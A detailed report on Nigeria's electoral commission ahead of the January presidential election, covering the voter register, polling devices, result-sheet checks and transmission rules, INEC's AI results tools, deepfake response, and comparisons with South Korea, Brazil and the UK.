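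INEC has not said whether its AI Division, part of Bayode's department, helped examine the photographs. The department that runs the registration technology has also provided much of the public explanation of what went wrong. Oby Ezekwesili, a former education minister, has called for an independent investigation, allAfrica reports. The campaign group SERAP has sued INEC and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, according to Premium Times' *SERAP sues NDPC, INEC over alleged AI manipulation of voters’ register* (2026).

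### Certification on 15 December

INEC is due to publish the final certified register on 15 December, 32 days before the presidential election. Amupitan expects it to contain about 100 million names. The 93.5 million voters registered for 2023 and the 9.8 million new registrations in the draft make about 103.3 million, and the removals reduce that to roughly 100.5 million, which is consistent with his estimate.

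The main danger now is that INEC will remove genuine voters from the register. It is deleting 2.4 million old entries in about five weeks, and if 1 percent of those decisions were wrong, 24,000 people could lose their registration. When a real person has two entries, INEC must remove only one. It does not appear to have announced another public display for these removals, so a voter may discover a mistake only by checking the final list.

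Fake entries left in the register after the clean-up would not automatically become votes, because nobody should pass accreditation using an entry with an invented face unless an official lets them through anyway.

Screenshots of the October draft could mislead people even after INEC corrects the register. Someone could post a genuine picture of a deleted record in January and claim it came from the final list. To check the claim, people would need to look up the same entry in the certified register.

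## What other safeguards did INEC list, and what can they do?

Most of the other safeguards INEC listed in November 2026 address ordinary problems, such as slow queues, flat batteries, too few staff and violence. They can still limit the damage from fakes, because late voting and late results leave more time for false claims. The best protection against a forged result sheet is an older safeguard, the photographs of genuine sheets on INEC's public portal, IReV. INEC has also added automatic checks on the figures before officers can upload a sheet. These catch arithmetic errors but would miss votes moved from one party to another.

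### The November list

Oketola read out most of the list in his speech at the CJID summit, allAfrica reports.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| About 57,000 new BVAS devices | Broken devices and long queues | INEC does not appear to have said how many will be spares |
| New batteries for existing devices | Loss of power before officers finish accreditation or send the result | A full battery does not help where there is no mobile signal |
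| At most 850 registered voters per device, down from 1,250 | Slow accreditation at large polling units | It may not be enough if each voter takes two minutes |
| About 1.41 million temporary staff, half for each election day | Understaffed polling units | There is little time to train them |
| Climate-controlled storage in the states | Heat damage to batteries and other materials | It may not be finished |
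| Election Risk Management tool | Violence and disruption in particular areas | A warning helps only if the police act on it |
| Joint committee with security agencies | Poor coordination before and during the vote | INEC does not command the police |

The storage is probably incomplete. THISDAY reported on 28 November that INEC had built it, but The Sun reported four days later that INEC was still building it.

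The roughly 700,000 temporary workers for the presidential vote amount to about four per polling unit, with very few left over for collation. INEC extended the application period by half a week, to 2 December. That left 45 days to select the workers and teach them to use the devices and a new electronic result form.

The risk tool is meant to identify places where violence is likely, so that the police can send more officers there. The allAfrica report says it "would" guide deployments for the Osun governorship election, but THISDAY had already reported in September that Osun voted on 15 August. Oketola may have meant that INEC had used the tool there, but the sentence is too unclear to show that it did. INEC does not appear to have published the tool's forecasts or compared them with what happened, so if it did use the tool in Osun, it is unclear whether the tool flagged Ilesa before the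 reported killings there.

The joint committee is the Inter-Agency Consultative Committee on Election Security, through which INEC works with the police and other agencies. It could help against fakes as well as violence. If a voice note circulates about gunmen attacking a polling unit, the local police commander needs to reach someone at INEC who can say whether the attack happened. INEC's rehearsal on 28 November let its state commissioners and the police test their communication channels and emergency response times.

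INEC also has a Media Trend Tool, which it planned to introduce in 2025. In a history of its technology, INEC describes the tool as a program that searches news articles, blogs and online mentions of the commission by keyword. It might pick up a written rumour about stolen ballot papers, but a keyword search would miss the same rumour in a voice note.

### Are 850 voters per device few enough?

INEC expects the new limit to reduce accreditation to between one and two minutes per voter. Whether a device can then accredit everyone in its queue depends on turnout. The table assumes 27 percent turnout, as in 2023. The first row shows the average polling unit, assuming 100 million registered voters and 177,000 units.

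| Registered voters on one device | Expected to vote | Time at 1 minute each | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 565 (average polling unit) | 153 | 2.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 850 (new limit) | 230 | 3.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 1,250 (old limit) | 338 | 5.6 hours | 11.3 hours |

Polls were open for six hours in 2023, from 8:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., and INEC scheduled the same hours for its rehearsal. A device with 850 registered voters can finish in that time if each voter takes no more than about 94 seconds, while the old limit allowed about 64 seconds each. The change is an improvement, but at two minutes per voter, a device at the new limit would still be working after 4 p.m.

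Most polling units are too small for the change to matter. It mainly helps larger ones, such as a unit with 1,200 registered voters, which could have had one device under the old limit but should now get two. The 57,000 new devices would be enough to give nearly a third of all polling units an extra one if INEC kept none as spares, but it will need some. In Osun, 1,328 of the 5,130 devices it deployed were backups, or about one for every three in use.

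The calculation also assumes low turnout. Amupitan said 53.7 percent of registered voters took part in 2011. At that rate, a device with 850 registered voters would need 7.6 hours even at one minute per voter. INEC is trying to raise turnout by letting people collect voter cards at all 8,838 registration areas instead of only at local government offices, which will make the queues longer if it works.

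Late opening would cause further delay. INEC said 94.5 percent of polling units in Osun had opened by 8:30 a.m. At the November rehearsal, Yiaga Africa found that voting had started in only 65 percent of places by 10 a.m., Premium Times reports. A polling unit that opened at 10 a.m. with 850 voters on its device would have to accredit each person in about 71 seconds to finish by 2:30 p.m.

In 2023, INEC's rules let people already in the queue at closing time vote. If INEC keeps that rule in January, a slow device will usually delay the count without stopping anyone from voting, although some people will give up and go home.

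### What the November rehearsal tested

INEC's rehearsal on 28 November covered accreditation, voting, counting and uploading at 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the total. According to allAfrica, officials used dummy ballots with fictitious party names. Anyone who saw a "result" showing Tinubu or Obi ahead could therefore have known it was false.

The technology worked well in some places and badly in others. Amupitan watched the exercise in Plateau State and called the performance impressive, according to allAfrica. But Yiaga Africa reported that some devices failed to scan and upload result sheets despite repeated attempts by presiding officers (Premium Times). *Low turnout, BVAS glitches mar INEC mock accreditation in Ondo* (Ayobami, 2026) also reports device problems in Ondo State. Without a national failure rate, it is hard to tell whether these were a few bad devices or a sign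 of what will happen in January.

Turnout was low in Ondo and uneven in Plateau, where some residents blamed poor publicity. The rehearsal was therefore a weak test of queues but a better test of uploading, because a polling unit has to send a result sheet however many people vote.

Even so, the portal will carry a much heavier load on 16 January. Each polling unit will produce separate results for the presidency, the Senate and the House of Representatives, so officers will have to upload about 530,000 sheets. Victoria Eta-Messi, INEC's director of voter education and publicity, said the volume of data had contributed to the failure of presidential uploads in 2023, and that the rehearsal would show whether the system could cope nationally. A rehearsal in a tenth of the polling units could not show that by itself. INEC has also completed a six-day stress test, according to Premium Times'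 *INEC ready to deliver credible elections in 2027* (2026). If that test simulated the full load, its results would be more informative than the rehearsal's, but INEC does not appear to have published them.

### What arithmetic can reveal

For 2027, the presiding officer must not only photograph the paper result sheet but also type its figures into an electronic version on the BVAS, called Form eEC8A. The device then runs two checks that Oketola described to THISDAY. The party scores must add up to the total number of valid votes, and the total number of votes cast must not exceed the number of voters the device accredited:

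$$v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n=V \qquad\text{and}\qquad V+R\le A$$

Here v₁ to vₙ are the party scores, V is the total of valid votes, R the number of rejected ballots and A the number of accredited voters. If either check fails, the device blocks the upload and the officer can correct the entry.

INEC introduced these checks well before the rehearsal. According to Business Today, Amupitan said in February 2026 that the commission had tested them in the Federal Capital Territory's local elections and in by-elections in Kano and Rivers states.

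The following example is invented. At a polling unit with 230 accredited voters, Party A won 120 votes, Party B 70 and Party C 30, and officials rejected 5 ballots.

| What the officer enters | A, B, C | Valid votes entered | Votes cast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true result | 120, 70, 30 | 220 | 225 | Accepted |
| A total with two digits swapped | 120, 70, 30 | 202 | 207 | Blocked, because the scores do not add up to 202 |
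| 40 invented votes for A | 160, 70, 30 | 260 | 265 | Blocked, because only 230 people were accredited |
| A's and B's scores exchanged | 70, 120, 30 | 220 | 225 | Accepted |
| 40 of B's votes given to A | 160, 30, 30 | 220 | 225 | Accepted |
| 5 invented votes for A | 125, 70, 30 | 225 | 230 | Accepted |

The checks are good at finding careless mistakes and crude ballot-stuffing. They cannot reveal a false result whose figures add up, even if it changes the winner. They also rely on the accreditation figure, so an officer who got the device to accredit people who never came to vote could add false votes without exceeding that figure.

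Eta-Messi said the system would block figures that did not match the paper form. To detect a mismatch, either software must read the handwriting in the photograph or a person must compare the photograph with the typed figures. The checks INEC has described include neither. If an officer typed 160 votes for A and 30 for B when the sheet gave them 120 and 70, someone would have to look at the photograph to notice.

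Blocking an upload could also hide evidence. Anyone could see and object to the over-voted sheets that reached IReV in 2023. Under the new system, such a sheet should never reach the portal, so outsiders would see only a missing result unless INEC published a list of blocked uploads and the reasons. An officer might also change a suspicious total until the device accepted it, which would hide the error. INEC could guard against this by keeping all rejected entries and letting party agents inspect them.

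### INEC's AI tools for checking results

Amupitan told the editors in Enugu that INEC's "intelligent AI tools" automatically detect "discrepancies or administrative errors" in result records before final validation, The Sun reports. It is unclear whether he meant the checks on the BVAS or a separate system. A basic calculator program could add up party scores without AI.

AI could help with harder tasks, such as reading the handwriting on each photograph and comparing it with the typed figures, which would catch an officer who typed 160 instead of 120. It could also flag a polling unit where turnout was far higher than in its neighbours, or where one party won every vote. But unusual results can be genuine, especially in a candidate's home town, and a careful forger would choose figures that looked normal.

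INEC has not said whether its tools do any of this. It does not appear to have published who made them, which records they examine, how often they miss errors or wrongly flag correct results, or what it means by "final validation". The meaning of that term matters because party agents are present for a check at the polling unit but not for one on a server in Abuja. In July, Yiaga Africa asked INEC to explain the purpose and expected length of its "backend validation" (Elijah, 2026, *Clarify Results Transmission Before 2027, Osun Gov’ship Polls, Yiaga Africa Tells INEC*). It also asked for the technical specifications and an independent assessment of BVAS and IReV.

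Amupitan promised human auditing and legal verification of every automated check. This is the right principle, but the workload could be heavy. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the presidential result sheets, people would have to review about 1,770 correct sheets while the country waited for a declaration.

People already do most of the review that the law requires. The presiding officer corrects mistakes at the polling unit. At the ward, a collation officer compares the paper sheet with the BVAS accreditation record and the image on IReV, in front of party agents, observers and security personnel. This comparison is the best chance of catching votes moved between parties, because the agents have their own signed copies of the sheet. But the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC), a Nigerian organisation that works on electoral reform, points out in *From Accreditation to Declaration*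 (2026) that the comparison relies on a competent and honest collation officer.

### The 2027 rules on sending results

The Electoral Act 2026 requires officers to send polling-unit results to IReV electronically, whereas the 2022 Act left the method to INEC. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026) explains that this was decisive in court after the 2023 election, because judges held that a breach of INEC's own guidelines was not enough to invalidate an election. A losing candidate can now argue that a missing upload broke the Act itself.

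Section 60(3) of the Act has an important exception, though. If a communication failure prevents the upload, the signed paper sheet becomes the basis for collation. What happens at a polling unit therefore depends on why the upload failed:

- If the figures fail the arithmetic checks, the officer has to correct them and try again.
- If there is no mobile signal, the BVAS encrypts the result, stores it and sends it automatically once the officer reaches an area with coverage on the way to the ward collation centre.
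- If the result still cannot be sent, collation goes ahead with the paper sheet, which travels under security escort.

The exception is necessary because a village without a signal could otherwise lose its votes. Amupitan has called network coverage the main obstacle to electronic transmission, according to Arise TV. But an officer who wanted to keep a sheet off the portal could claim that the network had failed. According to a legal analysis in The Guardian Nigeria, the Act does not define a communication failure or require the official to document one, yet the candidate challenging the result has to prove the case. The Act also sets no deadline for the mandatory upload, according to the law firm OAL's *The Electoral Act 2026*, although the Act does penalise people who frustrate transmission.

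It would help if the BVAS logged each attempt to send a result, with the time, place and signal strength, and INEC published the logs. INEC can add procedures like this through its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026), which it issued under the new Act. After 2023, however, the courts gave such rules less weight than the Act.

If someone disputes a result during collation, the collation officer must check the original paper sheet, the accreditation data on the device, the transmitted accreditation data and the transmitted result under section 62 of the Act. PLAC's summary does not rank them, but INEC (2023) explained that under the 2022 law, the electronically transmitted result would settle a dispute about the paper one. Yiaga Africa asked INEC in July to say which version prevails when they differ. Without a clear answer, two collation officers could resolve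 the same conflict in opposite ways.

If a mistake is found during collation, officials must add up the results again. INEC can also review a declaration in limited circumstances, for example if someone forced the returning officer to make it. This gives a candidate a possible remedy besides going to court, but people will already have heard the wrong winner announced.

INEC's recent uploads show how many results could be missing at first. After the February elections in the capital territory, Kano and Rivers, INEC (2026) said that more than 93 percent of polling-unit results were on IReV by 2 p.m. the next day. Amupitan later gave an average of 97 percent for the capital territory. These are good figures for small elections, but if 7 percent of results were missing at the same point after the January election, that could be about 12,400 polling units. In an election with 25 million voters,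 they would account for roughly 1.75 million votes, about Tinubu's margin over Atiku in 2023.

The votes would still count, since officials can collate results from the paper sheets. But outsiders could not yet confirm the winner of a close race from IReV alone, and a forger could invent a sheet for a polling unit whose result was missing. INEC could make such forgery harder by listing the polling units that have not reported and the reason for each delay.

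### A disputed result sheet from Osun

A case from Osun shows how IReV can expose a forgery. Within about a day of the August governorship vote, an X user posted an image of a Form EC8A from the Isale Aro Salvation Army 1 polling unit in Osogbo, the state capital. The party figures contained discrepancies, and the caption accused the APC of desperation. A second user shared a similar version, which drew more than 125,000 engagements.

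CDD Fact Check's *Has the Viral Result of Polls in Osun Governorship Election Been Manipulated?* (2026) compared the viral image with the sheet INEC had uploaded to IReV for the same polling unit. The uploaded sheet did not have the discrepancies, so CDD concluded that someone had manipulated the image. The check did not involve a deepfake detector, and the claim was not among the 22 Osun claims counted earlier.

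CDD's verdict was "TRUE", meaning that the image had been manipulated, but people who saw only the label could think the image was genuine. CDD did not list the vote figures in either version, so readers have to open both images to see what changed. It also did not say who altered the sheet or how, so the case does not confirm the APC's claim that Accord supporters were spreading AI-generated results. Ordinary photo editing would have been enough to alter the sheet.

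The comparison is strong evidence, but it depends on INEC having uploaded the right sheet. IReV shows what the presiding officer sent, so if the officer changed the figures before photographing the sheet, the false version would look official. Images can also differ for innocent reasons, such as a party agent photographing a sheet before the officer corrected a mistake. In a serious dispute, the best next step is to compare the IReV image with the signed copies held by agents from rival parties. If several of those copies match each other but not the portal, INEC needs to explain the discrepancy.

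A fact-checker can do this for one polling unit in minutes, but not for thousands in one night. The method is also much less useful for a forged ward or state total, which has no official counterpart on IReV. Yiaga Africa has asked INEC to put ward and local government results on IReV too, along with each polling unit's accreditation figure. A newsroom could then check a supposed total for Kano by adding up the state's 44 local government results instead of transcribing thousands of handwritten sheets.

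## Are Nigeria's institutions ready?

Nigeria's institutions are only partly ready. INEC has improved its voting equipment and run several state elections in the past year, but it has not published the rules or test results that outsiders need to judge its AI. Nigeria still lacks a standing arrangement for answering a dangerous fake within an hour or two. INEC has accepted many of its critics' demands in principle, often without saying when it will meet them. Unlike INEC, the election authorities of South Korea and Brazil can have false content removed, but critics in both countries say officials have taken down too much.

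### Low trust in INEC

In the November Deutsche Welle report that allAfrica republished, Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, an election consultant at the Centre for Democracy and Development, said AI "intrusion" into INEC's portal could damage the commission's credibility, given how little confidence people already have in it. He may have meant AI-assisted hacking or fake records like the photographs in the voters' register. In both cases, people who already suspect INEC are likely to see a technical fault as rigging.

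INEC does not appear to have answered him directly, but Amupitan had addressed the same concern at Chatham House two weeks earlier. INEC (2026) reports that he asked Nigerians to judge him by the elections he had run: governorship votes in Anambra, Ekiti and Osun, local elections in the capital territory, and 16 legislative by-elections. Anambra's 2021 election took about five days to conclude, he said, while INEC declared the latest results in Anambra and Osun the day after voting.

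Declaring results faster helps against fakes because it leaves less time for invented results to spread. But a single state is much easier to manage than a national election, and the public is not yet persuaded. Yiaga Africa's September survey, conducted after the Osun vote, still found confidence in INEC down 11 points from the previous round.

Some critics think technology is the wrong solution. Yunusa Tanko, who coordinates the Obidient Movement of Peter Obi's supporters, said in September that Nigeria's main electoral problems were transparency, accountability and the independence of its institutions. According to allAfrica's *Obidient Movement Queries INEC's Proposed Deployment of Ai for 2027 Elections* (2026), he also alleged that officials who managed INEC's computer systems in 2023 were still in critical positions. A harsher commentary from International IDEA, written before the new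 Electoral Act passed, described recent elections as tools that "captured institutions" use to protect those in power, though it acknowledged that the new chairman had promised to do better.

Tanko speaks for a candidate who lost in 2023, so he has an interest in blaming the people who ran that election. INEC does not appear to have replied to his allegation. Replacing its senior technical staff 41 days before the vote would be risky. His other request, for independent testing of INEC's AI before use, is reasonable whatever his motives.

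### Who checks INEC's own AI?

Mgbeahuruike says the danger AI poses to elections comes from "the absence of effective accountability for its deployment", not from the technology itself. He wants independent scrutiny and human oversight. AI that checks results is the most sensitive case, because a mistake could delay a genuine result on election night.

Amupitan told the AI and Democracy Forum in October that these checks could use algorithms to find inconsistent figures, unusual patterns and poor-quality images in polling-unit results before INEC's system accepted them, according to allAfrica's *Ai Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026). International IDEA's profile of INEC, on Arizona State University's website, also describes AI that checks whether the official result on the paper sheet matches the figure the officer submitted. If the software can read thousands of people's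 handwriting, this comparison could catch errors that the voting device's arithmetic checks miss.

Atiku's campaign objected to this part of the system on 20 November. In a petition to Amupitan, it said INEC was adding AI and "intelligent document processing" between its Data Verification and Authentication System and IReV. Atiku worried the software might hold back a valid sheet because of poor light, worn paper or unfamiliar handwriting, according to allAfrica's *INEC Must Open Its AI System to Independent Audit Before Touching Results* (2026). He also feared it might treat similar errors differently in different places.

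Uneven delays could happen without anyone intending them. The software might, for example, wrongly flag 1 percent of sheets photographed in good light and 4 percent of those photographed in poor light. If the poorly lit polling units favoured one candidate, more of that candidate's results would reach the portal late. Early totals would then understate his support, and his followers might think INEC was hiding his votes.

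Atiku asked INEC for several things:

- the software's developers, suppliers and sources of training data
- the criteria for flagging a sheet and the procedure for reviewing it
- access to the source code and decision logs for independent experts, party representatives and civil society technologists
- a live display where parties could watch for unusual delays
- a guarantee that AI could not delete, change or permanently block a result

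He wanted the audit finished before INEC's rehearsal on 28 November, eight days after his statement. That would have been very little time to examine source code and training data properly. INEC does not appear to have replied, and there is no sign that the audit took place.

INEC could fairly keep the exact thresholds secret, as with a deepfake detector, but it could publish the review procedure with little risk because this would not help someone forge a result. A party agent needs to know who reviews a flagged sheet, how long that person has, and how to challenge a mistake.

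Premium Times reported in October that a former INEC commissioner also wanted the commission to publish clear rules before using AI to manage results. Samson Itodo, who runs Yiaga Africa, told the forum that rebuilding public confidence would be a major challenge, and his organisation warned against using opaque AI systems for results.

INEC says people will stay in charge. Amupitan told the forum that algorithms "must never decide the 2027 vote" and that AI would complement human oversight and the legal process for declaring results. This is reassuring about the final decision, but AI that misreads a correct sheet could still cause delays because it is unclear who can overrule it.

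INEC also plans outside reviews of its AI. Its partners for the reviews are the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Society of Engineers, according to International IDEA's profile. Their reviews would be more convincing than ones by INEC's own staff, but would reassure voters only if the findings were public, and none appear to be.

### Can INEC answer a fake quickly?

Daily Trust made the clearest argument about speed in its editorial *INEC Must Brace Up for Ai Threat* (2026), which allAfrica republished on 30 September. The newspaper accepted that AI fakes were a serious danger but said that recognising this was only the first step. It wanted INEC to assess the likely threats, test its systems and have national and state teams that could answer a damaging lie within the same news cycle. It also warned INEC not to use AI as an excuse for its own failures.

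INEC had promised a rapid-response system earlier that month, as Arise News' *AI disinformation threatens election credibility* reported. The editorial itself credits INEC with auditing its technology, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. INEC was also training its public affairs officers to verify claims and escalate urgent ones. It then held the rehearsal it had been considering. But it does not appear to have published the threat assessment Daily Trust asked for, or shown that the rapid-response system works.

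The rehearsal gave some discouraging evidence about how well INEC communicates. Reporters for The Sun found that few people in most states knew about the exercise. At one polling unit in Kano with 2,148 registered voters, nobody had taken part by 10 a.m. Another recorded eight participants out of 736. In Kogi, many residents did not know about the rehearsal, although INEC's state commissioner said publicity had been sufficient.

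Amupitan replied that low turnout did not necessarily mean INEC had failed to mobilise people, because a monthly clean-up day may have kept them at home. That is plausible, and many people who knew about the mock election probably saw no reason to queue for it. But INEC had more than two weeks to announce the mock election, and on the morning of a real one it might have only an hour to tell people in Kano that a message postponing the vote was fake.

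The Sun's reporters also found that officials were missing for hours in Kaduna and that materials arrived late in Enugu and Imo. Such delays would make a false message about a postponement easier to believe, since voters who arrive at an empty polling unit have some reason to think it is true.

### Warnings from outside INEC

People have been asking about INEC's capacity for more than a year. In TechCabal's *Road to 2027* (2025), the AI ethicist Kingsley Owadara said that besides setting up new divisions, INEC needed to train election officials, cybersecurity experts and fact-checkers. He also proposed limiting what AI models can generate, detecting fakes with forensic tools and removing harmful material. INEC can do some of the detection itself, but it depends on technology companies for the rest.

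In March, an opinion article in The News Nigeria (2026) asked how prepared INEC was to answer viral falsehoods in real time and urged it to hire data scientists if it had none. INEC has not published the AI Division's staff numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has hired any.

About six months before the vote, the division had yet to launch any major programmes, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared*. INEC does not appear to have answered that criticism directly. Amupitan said in October that INEC had tested some AI systems for planning deliveries in elections held since he took office, and that materials had arrived earlier as a result. The division may therefore have done useful work out of public view, but earlier deliveries are weak evidence that it can handle deepfakes.

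The report that TechCabal covered also estimated that more than four in ten people in the South-East who get political information on WhatsApp, X or TikTok would share it or act on it without checking. People also share things they doubt or want to mock, so the report goes too far when it describes a pipeline from AI content to "mass belief". The estimate is still a good reason to correct a fake early, before people forward it to groups that INEC cannot see.

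Babatunde asked in the subtitle of his October article for Premium Times whether Nigeria was ready. If AI makes propaganda as cheap to produce as he argues, INEC needs to prepare for many fakes at once. A team that can investigate one recording carefully might fall behind when twenty arrive in a morning. INEC does not appear to have replied to the article.

### Coordination and the official chatbot

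Nigerian institutions have met many times to discuss working together. In May 2026, regulators spent two days in Lagos adapting a West African guide on information integrity to Nigerian law, according to Media Rights Agenda. Its *Information stakeholders call for rights respecting measures* lists editors, fact-checkers and Yiaga Africa as attendees too. In October, INEC proposed a coalition with several of the same groups.

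On 2 November, Amupitan told a summit in Abuja that warning people about deepfakes was no longer enough. He said Nigeria "urgently requires" a coordinated system in which public authorities, security agencies, fact-checkers, media and platforms could check evidence and pass on urgent cases without delay (allAfrica's *Polls* (2026)). This is the right goal, but his call for it suggests that Nigeria still had no such system 75 days before the election, despite months of meetings.

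At the same summit, Attahiru Jega, who chaired INEC during the 2011 and 2015 elections, proposed a framework for rapid response and a chatbot that would answer voters' questions using officially verified information. INEC already has a public demonstration of such a chatbot, AskINEC. International IDEA reports that it will initially work in English, with Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin planned for later.

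A chatbot could answer thousands of people at once, but its answers depend on the documents INEC gives it. If INEC postponed voting in two wards, AskINEC could give the wrong answer until someone added the notice. A voter who trusted a fake voice note might not think to check. The missing languages are also a serious limitation, because the chatbot would be most useful against a rumour in Hausa if it could answer in Hausa.

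### What the October forum recommended

The forum's outcome document, summarised in allAfrica's *INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026), turned many of these concerns into specific requests. It warned that errors in matching voters' faces or fingerprints could affect their right to vote, and that errors in reading result sheets could damage trust in the election outcome.

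| Request to INEC | INEC's response by early December |
|---|---|
| Publish its rules for using AI | Amupitan said INEC had adopted its governance framework, but the text does not appear to be public |
| Publish a protocol for capturing, checking and collating result sheets, including how to settle discrepancies | INEC has described parts of the process but does not appear to have published a full protocol for the AI checks |
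| Have independent experts audit election technology before the vote | INEC plans outside reviews, with no published results |
| Have a person review AI alerts before deleting a voter or rejecting a result | INEC committed to a binding principle of human oversight |
| Buy technology transparently and hold suppliers accountable | INEC has not identified the suppliers of its results AI |

The document also recommended that parties adopt a code of conduct on AI and that newsrooms set up digital forensics desks. A code could stop official campaigns from posting fakes of their opponents, though many of the known fakes came from ordinary accounts. A forensics desk would help a large newsroom in Lagos or Abuja, but a community radio station with three employees probably can't afford one. A shared desk that fact-checkers run and small stations can call may be more practical.

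ECOWAS and its network of electoral commissions said they would finish common guidelines on AI in elections. The published summary of their forum gives no completion date, so Nigeria cannot count on having the guidelines for the January elections.

### How South Korea, Brazil and the UK compare

South Korea's National Election Commission has much stronger powers than INEC. Since January 2024, the country's Public Official Election Act has banned realistic AI-made video, images and sound in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. If the commission asks a website to delete illegal election material, the website must comply without delay.

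The South Korean commission also has a procedure for suspected deepfakes. Staff first look and listen for signs of AI, then use detection software, and consult outside experts if they are still unsure. INEC could adopt the same steps without a new law.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court both organises elections and rules on disputes about them, so it can order a platform to remove a post. Under a rule it adopted in October 2022, a platform that failed to remove false election content within two hours faced fines of at least 100,000 reais for each further hour. Around election day, the deadline fell to one hour. In 2024 the court also banned deepfakes from campaigns and required labels on other AI-made campaign material.

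Like INEC, the UK's Electoral Commission cannot order a platform to remove a deepfake. In 2026 it began piloting detection software with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. Its job is smaller than INEC's because local officials run the polling stations and count the votes.

| | Nigeria | South Korea | Brazil | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to order removal | No | Yes | Yes, through a court | No |
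| Published way of judging a suspected deepfake | None | Staff, then software, then experts | Judges weigh the evidence in each case | Software in a pilot |
| Work with platforms | Separate promises from several companies | Joint pledge by companies in 2024 | Signed agreements with major platforms | Voluntary cooperation |
| Speed | INEC aims to answer within one news cycle | Removal "without delay" | Removal within one or two hours under the 2022 rule | No legal deadline for removal |
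| Outside scrutiny | Reviews planned | Objections from websites and appeals to courts | Appeals to the Supreme Court on constitutional questions | Oversight by Parliament |

The speeds in the table are mostly for removing content, but for a false claim about voting, correction is probably more urgent. If a platform deleted a fake announcement that voting had been postponed within an hour, people who had already heard it might still stay at home. INEC could issue a correction in the same hour without any power over the platform.

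### Do removals protect voters?

South Korea's electoral commission counted 388 violations of its deepfake rules around the April 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 around the June 2025 presidential election. The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or both, because AI generators improved between the two votes and the government's forensic laboratory supplied a new detection tool.

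These counts do not show how many voters the commission protected. If 20 people had each seen 10,000 posts before removal, the posts would have had 200,000 views in total, fewer than the 297,000 views of one old video of Osun's governor that circulated in August. To judge whether a removal system worked, researchers would need to know how long each post stayed up, how many people saw it and whether copies kept spreading.

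The number also combines forged election notices with material that may have done little harm, so it is a poor measure of danger. During the 90 days, South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign content even if it is labelled, which means a flattering video from a candidate's supporter could break the law.

South Korean authorities have also removed political satire. In February 2024, the country's communications standards regulator blocked an edited video in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess to ruining the country. Its creator had assembled the video from real footage and described it as fictional. The election commission did not issue the order, but the case shows how readily officials may treat mockery of a president as disinformation.

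Brazil's court has faced similar criticism. In October 2022 it made the media company Brasil Paralelo wait until after the presidential run-off to release a documentary about the stabbing of Jair Bolsonaro. Supporters said the court was protecting the election from disinformation, while critics called the order prior censorship because it came before the public could see the film. The rule the court adopted that month let its president extend a removal order to identical content without a new request. This made it harder to evade an order by reposting, but gave one person a great deal of power.

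Strong powers do not guarantee public trust. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the country's election commission, citing suspicions about its computer systems. Many of his supporters believed claims of election fraud, even though courts had rejected them. INEC should not expect the power to delete posts to persuade voters who think it is dishonest.

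The same power would probably be more controversial in Nigeria, because the president has a role in choosing INEC's members and the Cybercrimes Act has been used against journalists. It would be safer for a court, rather than INEC, to decide removals. Judges could be on duty on election day to hear urgent requests, limited to false claims about when, where or how to vote and false declarations of results. INEC would have to show evidence, and the person who posted the material could appeal. Even then, opposition voters would need to trust the judges.

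### What Nigeria could fix before 16 January

INEC could publish its governance framework almost immediately, since Amupitan says the commission has adopted it. It could also publish a short procedure for flagged result sheets that names an officer in each state and sets a time limit for decisions. During the count, it could list how many sheets the software had flagged in each state. Parties could then see, without access to the source code, whether delays were concentrated in one area.

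A full audit of the results software is unlikely in 41 days, but a useful test is still possible. INEC could have independent experts read 1,000 result sheets from the November rehearsal and compare their figures with the software's. If they found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. Across about 177,000 presidential result sheets, that could still mean up to about 530 mistakes, so INEC would still need human reviewers. The sample should include plenty of creased sheets and dark photographs, because Atiku is worried about those.

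The commission could also rehearse its response to a deepfake. It might create a fake Hausa voice note about a postponement, share it only with a test group, and measure how long its staff took to confirm it was false and get a correction to radio stations. The exercise would be cheap, and INEC would learn whether its state offices could act without waiting for Abuja. The rehearsal would also give INEC a reason to agree on emergency contacts with Meta, TikTok and X before the real election.

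Other gaps will take longer to close. A duty to remove election fakes within a few hours would need legislation, or at least a new binding rule with a clear legal basis, and lawmakers should not rush it through in the last weeks of a campaign. INEC's plan to build more of its own AI and rely less on outside suppliers depends on hiring and keeping skilled staff. Newsrooms will need money for forensic work well after January.

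Making INEC more independent of the president would be the hardest change. The constitution sets out how he appoints INEC's members, so changing that process would need a two-thirds majority in each house of the National Assembly and approval from at least 24 of the 36 state assemblies.
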